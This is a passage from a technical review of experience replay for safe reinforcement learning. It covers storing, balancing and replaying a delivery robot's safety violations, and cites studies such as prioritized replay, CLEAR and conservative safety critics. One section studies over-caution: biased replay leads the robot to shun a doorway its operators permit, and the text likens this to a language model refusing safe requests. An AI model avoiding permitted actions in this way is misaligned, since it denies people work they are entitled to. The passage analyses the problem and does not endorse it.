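Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, recommend storing less than the full path to a violation. Their method infers an unknown safety rule from an expert's demonstrations. A policy is trained to earn more reward than the expert did, and a network compares its paths with the expert's and marks the states that the expert seems to have avoided deliberately. Once the policy avoids a forbidden area, it produces no more data from there, and the network may mark the area as safe again, which Peng and Billard call "constraint forgetting".

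Constraint memory replay ranks the states that the network judges forbidden in each round and saves the most clearly forbidden half, third or fifth, depending on the task. The researchers found this better than saving whole paths, which would take more memory and could make the forbidden area too large. Over five runs in each of three simulated environments, the saved states made the inferred rule more accurate. The gain was clearest around an irregular obstacle, where accuracy fluctuated without them, and minor for a straight wall. Each test involved one environment, with no later tasks.

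This differs from the advice to store the run-up because the two methods use their records differently. Peng and Billard treat every stored state as forbidden, so storing a harmless approach would teach their network to forbid it too. A violation buffer can avoid this by storing each step of the run-up with its true cost, usually zero, so that the agent learns the danger from the sequence.

Their ranking relies on the network to select the states that are the clearest examples, so an early error can enter the memory and reinforce itself. Using the recorded cost instead avoids this problem whenever a cost is available.

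### Balancing different kinds of hazard

Reserving 1,000 slots requires the designer to guess how many violations there will be. The class-balancing reservoir in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Chrysakis and Moens, 2020) avoids this guess. It stores every item until it is full. After that, a new item from a class that has never been the largest in memory replaces a random item from the largest class. An item from a class that is or once was the largest can only replace an item of its own class, with probability m/n, where m is the number of items of that class in memory and n is the number seen so far.

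If the stream contains C classes and the memory has B slots, this rule keeps every member of any class with fewer than B/C members. With two classes, violations and everything else, the robot's 10,000 slots are enough to keep up to 5,000 violations, so all 1,000 falls remain in memory after ten tasks.

Chrysakis and Moens tested the method on image streams in which some classes were up to 100 times rarer than others. With 500 slots, it reached 83.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reservoir. On a harder 100-class dataset, with 1,000 slots, it reached 40.2%, compared with 28.1%. The robot's violations are about 100 times rarer still, but the guarantee holds at any degree of imbalance if the labels are correct. Image datasets come with correct labels, which a robot may not have.

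The method balances only between classes that the designer has defined. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) notes that with a single class, the method becomes an ordinary reservoir. Suppose the robot has fallen 1,000 times and hit a glass door ten times, and all of these accidents belong to one class, violations. If the buffer has room for 47 accidents, a random selection contains a glass-door collision less than half the time. If falls and collisions are separate classes, the buffer keeps all ten collisions.

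Fixed quotas for each type would also protect the collisions, but Buzzega and colleagues point out that when classes arrive one after another, fixed quotas leave most of the buffer empty at first. Their method, like the class-balancing reservoir, removes items from whichever class has the most stored.

Accidents of the same type can be near-copies of one another. Suppose 900 of the robot's falls came from the left at low speed, 80 from straight ahead and 20 from reversing out of the lift. A random sample of 47 would include about 42 from the left and one from the lift, with a 38% chance of including none from the lift. *D-CBRS* (2022) identifies this weakness in the class-balancing reservoir, which treats every member of a class as equally informative.

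*Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* proposes measuring variety by comparing how stored items would change the network's weights. When Chrysakis and Moens ran this method, it took more than ten times as long per batch as reservoir sampling and did worse on the 100-class images. For a robot with only 47 accidents to compare, measuring the distance between states is probably enough.

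### A violation buffer, step by step

The procedure below combines these ideas. It stores accidents as segments, each with a violation and up to k steps before it. No published experiment has tested this exact combination.

```
M    = number of segments the buffer can hold     (47)
k    = length of the run-up                       (20 steps)
eps  = distance below which two segments count as the same

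for each new transition x:
    if x starts an episode: empty recent
    if x.cost == 0:
        append x to recent and keep only the last k steps
        continue
    if the step before x was also a violation:
        continue                       # one accident, one segment

    segment = recent + [x]
    empty recent
    h = hazard type of x               # which cost rose

    if a stored segment of type h lies within eps of segment:
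        add 1 to its count
        with probability 1/count: overwrite its steps with segment
        continue

    seen[h] = seen[h] + 1
    if the buffer holds fewer than M segments:
        store segment with count 1
    else if h has never been the largest type in the buffer:
        delete a random segment of the largest type
        store segment with count 1
    else:
        with probability stored[h] / seen[h]:
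            overwrite a random segment of type h with segment, count 1
```

If falls, collisions and other hazards each have their own cost, the costs can identify the hazard type. With a single cost, the designer could group violations by place or by similarity. The count records how many similar accidents each segment represents. Without it, removing near-duplicates would make 900 falls from the left look as rare as one fall from the lift. If eps is too large, the buffer merges slow approaches with fast ones, even though fast ones need earlier braking.

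Safe passes should go in a second list. Whenever the robot comes within eps of the first step of a stored segment and completes the next k steps at zero cost, those steps are added to the list as a counterpart to the accident. Storing one counterpart for each of the 47 segments uses at most 1,000 of the ordinary slots.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose the robot's downward-facing sensor mistakes a dark carpet in building 3 for a drop and reports 5,000 false falls. They have the same type as the real ones, so the limit on each type doesn't help. If the buffer picked 47 segments at random from all 6,000 reported falls, only about eight would be real. Merging near-duplicates reduces the problem because most of the false falls come from similar approaches to the same carpet and end up in a few segments.

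Those few segments then stay in memory for the remaining seven buildings. A first-in-first-out buffer would have discarded the error within 10,000 steps, but protecting memories from forgetting also protects false ones. The robot won't correct the mistake by itself, because it now avoids the carpet and so never records a safe crossing. The bound on lost reward still applies, because its proof covers any region where the agent is penalized, rightly or wrongly. A carpet on the robot's best route therefore raises ε as a real hazard would. Lipton and colleagues also prove that errors in the fear model shrink as its data grow, but that result covers errors from having too few examples, not from a sensor that is wrong every time.

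A small buffer is useful because a person can check it. At ten steps a second, the 47 segments are less than two minutes of video. In *Look Before You Leap*, simple judgements about whether a state was catastrophic took about 0.1 seconds each, and labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. Checking only what the buffer keeps would take far less time than labelling the whole stream.

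A missed violation is harder to repair. If the robot scrapes a parked pram and no sensor notices, the cost is zero, the buffer stores nothing, and the scrape may even end up in the list of safe passes. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, a simulated environment in which death ends the episode without any penalty. A buffer that stores only steps with a recorded cost would stay empty there. Treating every unexplained end of an episode as a possible violation would catch some of these cases. It wouldn't catch harm that shows up late, such as a motor that fails an hour after the robot crosses a wet floor, because the 20 steps before the failure don't include the crossing.

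### Hazards the agent has never met

A storage rule can only keep accidents that have already happened. If the first glass door is in building 6, the robot arrives with nothing in memory about glass doors, and any caution has to come from their similarity to hazards it already knows. If it then hits the door halfway through task 6, an ordinary reservoir of 10,000 slots would store the collision with a probability of 0.18%. The violation buffer is certain to store it, replacing a segment from the largest type.

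A designer can also fill the buffer before the robot needs it. To collect enough unsafe examples in simulation, *Look Before You Leap* sometimes started the agent close to an obstacle. It also hid the penalty for hitting the obstacle, so that the agent wouldn't learn to stay away too soon. The paper suggests that existing logs containing catastrophes could reduce the labelling work. An off-policy agent could in principle train on falls from another robot's logs if the two robots have similar sensors and brakes.

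Sanchez and colleagues replace the agent's own accidents with examples from others. They give it a few short image sequences that show dangerous behaviour, and a network with a separate memory compares what the agent is seeing with those sequences. The penalty increases with the similarity. The agent learned to avoid the fatal states without experiencing them first. Changing the threshold for its fear response changed how cautious it was and produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders.

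## How often should stored violations be replayed?

Suppose falls and the steps before them fill 1,000 of the 10,000 slots in the delivery robot's memory. These records have no effect until training uses them, and each batch holds only 256 transitions. The best-known rule for choosing which transitions to replay is based on prediction error, which worked badly at the five intersections for choosing which ones to keep.

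### Prioritized replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) addresses only which stored transitions to train on, not which ones to store. The method samples a transition more often when the Q-function predicts it badly. Its error δ is the signed version of the error used for the surprise score in the intersection experiments.

The sampler gives each new transition the highest priority in the memory, so that training soon uses it. It then draws transition i with probability

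$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},\qquad p_i=|\delta_i|+\varepsilon ,$$

and after each use it replaces the old priority with the new error. The exponent α sets how strongly errors matter. At 0 the draw is uniform, and at 1 a transition with twice the error comes up twice as often. The small constant ε keeps a transition with no error from dropping out entirely.

Drawing some transitions more often than others distorts the averages that the network learns. To counter this, the training procedure multiplies each update by an importance weight,

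$$w_i=\Big(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\Big)^{\beta},$$

where N is the number of stored transitions, and then divides by the largest weight so that no update grows. A β of 0 means no correction and a β of 1 a full one. Schaul and colleagues used an α of 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over training, because they expected the distortion to matter most near the end.

Prioritized replay learns well from rare events. In a toy problem where only one of up to 131,070 stored transitions carried a reward, prioritized sampling learned the correct values with orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform sampling. On Atari games, a variant that ranks transitions by error improved the score in 41 of 49 games. In a small image test with 99% of the examples of five digits removed, prioritized sampling nearly matched a network trained with knowledge of the imbalance. In all these tests, the network still had something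 to learn from the rare items.

### Why a learned lesson loses its priority

Sampling by error has the same weakness as storing by error, because a fall loses its high score once the robot predicts it correctly. Suppose the error on the 1,000 accident records has shrunk to 0.01, while a typical corridor transition still has an error of 0.5. With an α of 0.6, the sampler draws each accident record about a tenth as often as a corridor record, since (0.01/0.5)<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 0.1. The accident records then make up about 1% of each batch, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

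Replaying a violation less often as its error shrinks makes sense for learning quickly, but it is a poor way to retain what was learned. The agent replays the violation less while it still remembers the lesson, and more only after it has started to forget. The estimate at the stairwell therefore drifts until its error is large enough to trigger the replay that stops the drift.

The sampler's priorities can also be out of date, because it updates a record's priority only when it draws that record. In this example it draws each accident record about once in 370 updates, so the priority would reflect the drift fairly soon. The wait is longer when the error is smaller or the memory is larger. Schaul and colleagues warn that under the greedy version, which always replays the transition with the largest error, a transition with a low error on its first visit may effectively never be replayed before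 a sliding memory discards it.

They suggest a staleness bonus, which raises a transition's priority the longer it goes unused. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) instead set a minimum priority of 1. Both errors in the robot's example are below 1, so every record would get the same priority and the accidents would again make up 10% of the batch.

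### Priorities that include cost

A safe agent usually has a second network, the cost critic, which predicts the future cost of an action in a state. Its prediction error can feed the priority too. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, did this for a simulated car, after noticing that the cost signal was close to zero almost all the time, with occasional spikes. Their priority is

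$$p_i=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_{r,i}|+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_{c,i}| ,$$

where δ<sub>r</sub> is the reward error, δ<sub>c</sub> the cost error, and ρ the ratio of the first to the second, kept between 0.2 and 5. The larger error gets the larger weight. A near miss with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 10 has a priority of 8.5, and an ordinary step with both errors at 0.1 has a priority of 0.1.

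Li and Okhrin trained the car for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in US cities, then tested it on 75 new scenes. The cost combined the probability of a collision with the likely harm, counted either for everyone on the road or for the car alone. They trained each agent under three cost limits, with and without prioritized replay.

| Cost limit | Risk to others, with prioritized replay | Risk to others, without |
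|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |

These figures are for the agents whose cost included everyone. When the cost included only the car itself, prioritized replay lowered the risk to others at two limits but raised it from 0.128 to 0.157 at the middle one. The differences are about as large as the variation between scenes. At a limit of 1.0, only the full agent converged in training while meeting the limit.

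The study is good evidence that prioritized replay helps an agent learn from sparse costs. It is weaker evidence that the cost term helps, because the comparison removed prioritized replay altogether instead of prioritizing by reward errors alone. The study also used a single driving task, so it did not test retention. Once a cost critic has learned about a fall, its error on that fall is small, so the fall's priority drops, just as it does with reward errors.

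### Fixed and adaptive shares

The simplest way to keep replaying violations the agent has already learned from is to reserve part of every batch for them, regardless of their error. The replay share is the fraction of each batch that comes from the violation buffer. Schaul and colleagues mention an early version of this method, an agent for text games that separated experiences with positive rewards from those with negative rewards and replayed a fixed fraction from each group.

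Ju and colleagues draw 80% of each batch from their unsafe buffer, a very large share. They also multiply an unsafe record's weight by 0.95 for each step before the failure, so records further from it count less. Their ablation varies how far ahead the predictor looks but not the 80% share, so their results show that 80% worked but not whether another share would work better.

Lam and Chhabra (2025), in *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, adapt the share of replay drawn from a special buffer to the agent's recent success rate. The share is largest while their simulated robot arm succeeds less than 40% of the time, then falls steadily to zero at 80%. The buffer holds the best half of recent episodes, not accidents, and the rule makes sense for learning one task quickly. Applied to a violation buffer, it would end replay of the stairwell violations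 as soon as the robot became good at avoiding the stairwell.

### Biased replay changes the answer

Replaying violations more often strengthens the agent's memory of them, but it can also change the values the agent learns. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) worked out what Q-learning converges to when the replayed experience is unrepresentative. Their agent keeps its estimates in a table. At each iteration it replays a stored transition with probability v, and otherwise takes a real step.

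Let q(s′, r | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. Let w(s, a, s′, r) be the probability that a replay draws that transition, and W(s, a) the sum of w over all outcomes of the action. The agent then learns as if the outcomes had the probabilities

$$\tilde q(s',r\mid s,a)=\frac{(1-v)\,q(s',r\mid s,a)+v\,w(s,a,s',r)}{(1-v)+v\,W(s,a)} .$$

If replay shows the outcomes of an action in their true proportions, the mixture equals q and nothing changes, however often the action comes up. If replay favours the bad outcomes, the agent learns as if they were more common than they are. The formula also assumes that the agent takes the action at every real step. For an action it seldom takes, replay makes up a larger share of the updates than the formula assumes, so the shift is larger.

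Szlak and Shamir prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the replay probabilities w converge to fixed values, the step sizes meet the usual conditions, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state it keeps visiting. The estimates converge to the correct values for the mixture, which are generally wrong for the real world. The theorem covers tables, not neural networks, and a buffer that keeps changing from building to building doesn't meet the condition on w.

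They then use the bias on purpose. Their replay rule favours actions whose rewards vary a lot, and among the outcomes of such an action it favours the worst:

$$w(s,a,s',r)=\frac{\mathrm{var}(s,a)}{\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}\mathrm{var}(\bar s,\bar a)}\cdot\frac{e^{-br}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-br'}}\cdot\frac{1}{L(s,a,r)} .$$

Here var is the variance of the rewards seen so far for an action, b is a constant (5 in the tests), and L is the number of different next states seen with that action and reward.

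The first test used a grid of 20 cells. Volatile moves gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, an average of 20. Other moves gave −1, and reaching the goal gave 150. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route through the volatile moves, while the biased learner, with v at 0.5, went around them. This is because, by a rough calculation, if half the updates for a volatile move use the −100 reward and the other half average 20, its overall average drops to −40, well below the −1 of other moves. A second theorem in the paper generalises this. When one action accounts for nearly all the variance, the agent abandons it if the alternative was behind by less than about v times the gap between the action's average and worst rewards, with a further adjustment for the states that follow.

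The second test used a 24-cell grid with a cliff. Each move went in a random direction 10% of the time, and a fall carried a penalty of 12. The ordinary learner walked along the edge, while the biased one stayed farther away. Two older risk-averse methods each solved only one of the two grids. One gives bad surprises more weight than good ones and failed at the cliff. The other plans for the worst case and failed on the first grid, where moves are deterministic and only the reward is random. The paper shows the routes each method learned but doesn't report accident rates. The grids are tiny, though the mathematical point doesn't depend on them.

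### A doorway the robot should be allowed to use

The same shift can make an agent avoid something its operators permit. Suppose the robot clips the frame on 1% of passes when it takes a narrow doorway at full speed. Each clip has a cost of 1, and the operators accept an average cost of up to 0.05 per pass, so the doorway is allowed.

Now suppose half of the updates for this action are replayed clips and the other half are ordinary passes. The agent sees a clip rate of

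$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.01=0.505 .$$

The agent's cost estimate approaches 50.5%, ten times the limit, and the agent stops using the doorway. This is over-caution, which means avoiding safe actions or, in a language model, refusing safe requests.

Even a modest replay share can make violations half of the agent's training data on an action. If replayed violations make up 10% of each batch and a tenth of them are clips at this doorway, those clips fill 1% of the batch. If full-speed passes through the doorway make up 1% of the ordinary transitions, they fill 0.9% of the batch. The clips are then slightly more than half of the data on going through the doorway at full speed.

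If a fraction g of an action's updates are replayed violations and the true violation rate is p, the estimated rate approaches g + (1 − g)p. To keep the estimate under a limit d, g must stay below (d − p)/(1 − p). For the doorway, g must stay below about 4%, or one update in 25.

### Importance weights and their price

Full importance weights remove the distortion. Clips are 1% of real passes and 50.5% of the updates, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0198. Clean passes are 99% of real passes and 49.5% of the updates, so each gets a weight of 2. The weighted average is 0.505 × 0.0198, or 1%, which matches the real rate of clips.

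Prioritized replay distorts the estimates in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its exponents α and β. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, with a squared-error loss, its average update equals the average update under uniform sampling with the error raised to the power 2 + α − αβ. A power of 2 gives the mean, and a higher power pulls the estimate towards outliers, which here are the clips. The doorway estimates can be worked out by hand if the priorities are always up to date.

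| How training draws the doorway's passes | Estimated clip rate | Under the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 1% | Yes |
| By priority, α = 0.6, full weights (β = 1) | 1% | Yes |
| By priority, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 3.3% | Yes |
| By priority, α = 0.6, no weights (β = 0) | 5.4% | No |
| Half replayed clips, no weights | 50.5% | No |

The loss also matters, because training on the absolute error instead of the squared error estimates the median instead of the mean. Fujimoto and colleagues consider the median a reasonable target because outliers affect it less. But it is dangerous for safety costs, since most passes through the doorway involve no clip and the estimated cost would be zero.

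The weights add noise but, perhaps unexpectedly, they make the clip rate easier to learn. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that updates vary least when records are drawn in proportion to the size of their gradients and the steps are of equal size. When the estimate is correct, the error is 0.99 on a clip and 0.01 on a clean pass, so drawing the two equally often is about ideal. The variance of the updates is then about 25 times lower than with uniform draws.

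Half of the doorway's updates now have almost no weight, so the robot's other estimates, such as how long the route takes, are based on half as much data from ordinary passes and have about twice the variance. If 90% of the updates were replayed clips, the variance would be about ten times what it would be without replay.

Records that the sampler seldom draws can also get very large weights. The well-learned fall in the earlier example is drawn at a tenth of the usual rate, so full correction gives it ten times the usual weight. If its estimate has drifted badly between draws, a single draw could cause a huge update. Dividing all the weights by the largest one prevents this but shrinks the other updates to about a tenth of their size. Keeping β below 1 is a compromise between noise and bias. When Schaul and colleagues tried full correction on a few games, learning was slower at first, but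 the agent was less likely to settle too early on a poor policy.

Full importance weights restore the average loss of uniform sampling, in which violations count for almost nothing, so they also remove the protection that replaying violations was meant to give. A designer can avoid this by correcting the proportions of each action's outcomes while keeping the extra weight on the situations where violations occur. In the doorway example, this means weighting clips by 0.02 and clean passes by 2, then multiplying both by the same factor, say 10. The estimated chance of a clip stays at 1%, but errors in that estimate count ten times as much in the training loss.

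This correction needs the true clip rate, which can't be calculated from the memory alone because the memory holds every clip but few of the clean passes. The weights in prioritized replay don't solve this, since they correct towards the contents of the memory. The robot therefore has to count passes and clips as they happen, and keep the counts after it has discarded most of the records.

### When the bias is harmless, and when it is useful

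If an action in a given state always has the same outcome, replaying it more often doesn't distort the estimate, because q and w in the mixture formula both put all their weight on that outcome. A wheel that rolls past the top stair always drops, so replaying the drop a thousand times gives the same estimate as replaying it once. The only drawbacks are that other experiences get a smaller share of the batch and that the network may wrongly predict a drop in similar places that are safe. However, the outcome must be deterministic given what the agent can observe. If the robot can't tell a wet floor from a dry one, a skid that always happens on wet floor looks random to it, and replaying the skid too often distorts the estimate again.

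Sometimes a designer wants cost estimates that are too high. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. Its method remembers risky regions and adds an artificial cost to nearby states, with a correction to control the bias. The paper reports far fewer violations with about the same reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why errors matter more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward critic can be wrong by a constant and still rank the actions correctly, but the agent compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so an underestimate can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. The method trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement. The paper notes that this shrinks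 the set of permitted policies.

Both methods have an explicit setting for caution. With oversampling, the margin depends on how many records of each accident are in the buffer, and nobody chose the doorway's margin of 49.5 percentage points. When an accident is bad enough to justify extra caution, it is better to lower the limit or raise the cost and keep the estimates accurate.

### Choosing a share and checking it

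None of these studies compares several replay shares and reports both accidents and over-caution at each, so a designer has to find the share by testing. The rough drift model from the buffer arithmetic favours starting at around 10%. If the error at the stairwell is inversely proportional to the share of violations in the loss, going from 1% to 10% cuts it by a factor of ten, while going from 10% to 20% only halves it and takes another 26 places in the batch from ordinary experience. The share should also have a floor, so that replay continues even when the agent has stopped committing violations. Raising the share can't make up for missing the steps that lead to a violation, which may be why Lipton and colleagues saw no benefit from oversampling catastrophic states alone.

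To check the chosen share, the designer can keep some accident records and some clean passes out of training, perhaps one in five of each, and compare the cost critic's predictions with what happened. If the predicted cost of the held-out accidents falls as training goes on, the robot is forgetting and the share is too low. If the predicted cost of the held-out clean passes rises well above the counted accident rate, the robot is becoming over-cautious. The designer can then correct the weights first and lower the share only if the problem remains.

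On flat ground, Ju and colleagues' predictor missed 8.0% of unsafe episodes, against 16.8% for a rival method, but raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, against 1.6%. They consider the extra alarms worth it. The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size, because the two methods differ in more than their sampling and the accuracy reported for both, about 62%, doesn't fit error rates this low.

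Predictions on stored records can't catch every mistake, because a robot that has stopped using the doorway collects no new passes through it. Someone has to make it try the doorway, in simulation or under supervision. About 60 passes in a row without a clip would show with 95% confidence that the clip rate is below 5%. Even if the true rate is 1%, the robot will complete 60 clean passes only a little more than half the time, so a single clip is a reason to continue the test rather than rule out the doorway.

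## What should the agent learn from a replayed violation?

A stored fall can change the delivery robot's behaviour only through the networks that train on it. These include the policy, the cost critic and usually a reward critic, which estimates future reward. Some designs add a classifier that recognises danger. The same record can help one network and harm another. The cost critic can learn from a fall that rolling forward at the top of the stairs is dangerous, but a policy that copies the recorded action learns to roll forward there.

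### The critics

Off-policy agents usually train both critics towards targets of the same form,

$$y_r=r+\gamma(1-z)\,Q_r(s',a'),\qquad y_c=c+\gamma(1-z)\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

where z is 1 if the episode ended at this step and 0 otherwise. The record supplies the state, the action and what happened next. The following action a′ comes from the current policy, so the target describes the robot as it is now, however old the record.

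For the reward critic, the main risk is learning from outdated penalties. Some agents store r − λc as the reward, but λ changes during training. Two identical falls, one stored when λ was 1 and the other when it was 40, would then give the critic very different rewards. Storing r and c separately avoids this.

The end-of-episode mark z also affects what the agent learns from a violation. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots keep driving after a collision. A collision earned −10 and reaching the goal +10. If a collision were not marked as terminal and the robot then backed off into a state worth 8, the collision's target would be about −10 + 0.99 × 8, or −2.1, which makes the crash look minor. They therefore mark every collision as terminal, so that its target is just the −10 penalty. They also leave out the first collision-free step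 afterwards, because driving on after a crash is not part of the task they test the robot on.

Allowing two collisions per episode instead of one raised the success rate in an unfamiliar environment from 74% to 80%. Allowing 50 gave worse results than allowing one, probably because near-identical crashes crowded the buffer. A filter that dropped collisions at almost the same heading as the previous one removed most of the sensitivity to the collision limit. The experiments did not test the terminal mark separately.

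When violations have a separate cost, marking them as terminal can make the reward critic overvalue them. Suppose the robot earns −1 per step until it delivers its parcel. A fall that ends the episode avoids the remaining penalties, so the reward critic gives the fall a higher value than a long, safe trip, and only the cost discourages the policy from falling. Setting the reward critic's target for a fall to the lowest possible total reward fixes this.

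### Conservative cost estimates

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, set the cost to 1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The cost critic then estimates the probability of failing. They bias it upwards on purpose by adding a term to its loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,Q_c(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\,Q_c(s,a)\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2 .$$

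Here D is the replay buffer. The first part raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the buffer, so an action the policy favours but has seldom tried looks risky. Before each move, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky. Across five simulated robot tasks, each learned separately, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

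In one of these tasks, a car had to avoid traps. The researchers also tried starting with 1,000 transitions already in the buffer, each labelled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. These lowered failure rates for every method they compared, and the conservative critic benefited most. The researchers report this only as learning curves, and the agent did not go on to a second task, so the result shows that a small labelled set can give a cost critic a good start, but not that the benefit lasts.

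The extra term fits badly with a violation buffer. If the critic were a table, its estimate would settle at

$$Q_c(s,a)=y_c+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

where b(a|s) is the share of the buffer's records of state s that contain action a. Suppose every record of the top stair shows the robot rolling forward, and the current policy never does. With the α of 0.5 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, the estimate for a certain fall drops from 1 to 0.5. It would rise again if the policy began to favour the move, but it is safer to apply the extra term only to ordinary records and train on violations with the squared error alone.

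### The danger classifier

A classifier such as the intrinsic-fear model trains on a label instead of a target that depends on later estimates. With ℓ = 1 for danger and 0 for safety, its loss is

$$-\ell\log F(s)-(1-\ell)\log\big(1-F(s)\big).$$

Learning from stored labels is simple and stable, but a label that means "a fall followed within 20 steps" depends on the policy that was controlling the robot at the time. An untrained robot may fall from a spot where the trained one would easily turn away, and the old label still marks the spot as dangerous. The cost critic doesn't have this problem, because its targets use the current policy.

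Labels that describe the recorded events themselves stay accurate for longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) trains a network to detect whether a whole stretch of behaviour broke a rule, such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps. The network learned from about 400,000 trajectories per task and classified 97% to 99% of them correctly.

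### Training the policy through the critics

Most off-policy safe agents improve the policy with a loss that Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, write as

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[-Q_r(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\,Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

The loss uses only the state from each record and scores the action the current policy would choose there. Replaying the state at the top of the stairs therefore trains the policy there without training it to repeat the old mistake.

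This works only if the cost critic is accurate and λ is large enough. If λ has dropped to zero after nine buildings without stairs, the cost term vanishes, and replaying a stairwell state trains the policy to maximize reward alone. If the quickest route leads over the edge, violation replay could speed up the forgetting it was meant to prevent.

### CLEAR

Unlike the loss above, CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), the method of Rolnick and colleagues, trains the policy on the recorded actions themselves. Half of its training data is new and teaches the current task, while the replayed half preserves what the policy learned on earlier tasks. For each replayed step, CLEAR uses the probability μ(a|s) that the old policy gave to every action and the old estimate of the state's value, V<sub>old</sub>.

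Since the old policy chose the actions, CLEAR corrects for the difference with a method called V-trace. It compares how likely the current and old policies are to take the recorded action, and caps the ratio:

$$\rho_t=\min\!\Big(\bar\rho,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big),\qquad u_t=\min\!\Big(\bar u,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

The value target for step j then sums the prediction errors over the next n steps, each weighted by these ratios:

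$$v_j=V(s_j)+\sum_{t=j}^{j+n-1}\gamma^{\,t-j}\Big(\prod_{i=j}^{t-1}u_i\Big)\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big).$$

The policy becomes more likely to take a recorded action that turned out better than expected, and less likely to take one that turned out worse, again in proportion to ρ. On replayed data only, CLEAR adds two cloning losses that hold the network close to its past outputs:

$$L_{\text{policy}}=\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad L_{\text{value}}=\big(V(s)-V_{\text{old}}(s)\big)^2 .$$

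The main test was the repeating cycle of three simulated tasks. The scores are averages over the whole of training.

| Training | Object search | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| In sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Replay with V-trace, no cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR, replayed data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

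Replay with V-trace accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of the gain, and cloning adds the rest. An agent trained only on replayed data learned later tasks worse, since each made up less of the buffer. On a sequence of six Atari games, CLEAR had a higher average score than plain training, elastic weight consolidation and a related method on three games, but did worse than plain training on two. All these results measure reward.

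### Why cloning a violation is dangerous

Rolnick and colleagues chose a policy-cloning loss that makes the current policy keep some probability on every action the old policy might have taken. This is the wrong guarantee for a violation, because it discourages the policy from ruling out the unsafe action. Suppose the untrained robot gave a probability of 0.6 to rolling forward at the top of the stairs. The cloning loss there is about 2.1 if the current policy gives that action a probability of 0.01, and about 3.5 if it gives 0.001. The loss grows as the policy gets safer and is lowest when the policy matches the untrained one. The value loss likewise pulls the network's predictions back to those it made before it learned about the fall.

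CLEAR mostly avoids this because it stores a random sample of all experience. The researchers argue that as training goes on, more of the replayed data comes from improved policies, so cloning increasingly preserves good behaviour. A violation buffer instead selects the moments when the policy was at its worst.

V-trace has a milder problem. If the robot rolls forward with probability 0.01 now and did so with probability 0.6 when it fell, ρ is about 0.017, so the fall gets less than 2% of its full weight. This is reasonable for estimating the value of the state, since the current robot would rarely fall there. But a state value doesn't record which action is dangerous. A Q-function records the danger of rolling forward in particular, and it can learn from the fall at full weight even when the policy avoids that action. A Q-function for cost therefore preserves a violation better than CLEAR's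 losses do. Rolnick and colleagues themselves suggest that corrections using Q-functions may work better when the old and new policies differ a lot.

### Old data in PPO

On-policy learners handle old violations even worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad q=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} .$$

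Here π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that collected the data, and the advantage A measures how much better the action was than the policy's average choice. The safe version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Clipping keeps q near 1 and suits data that is only a few updates old.

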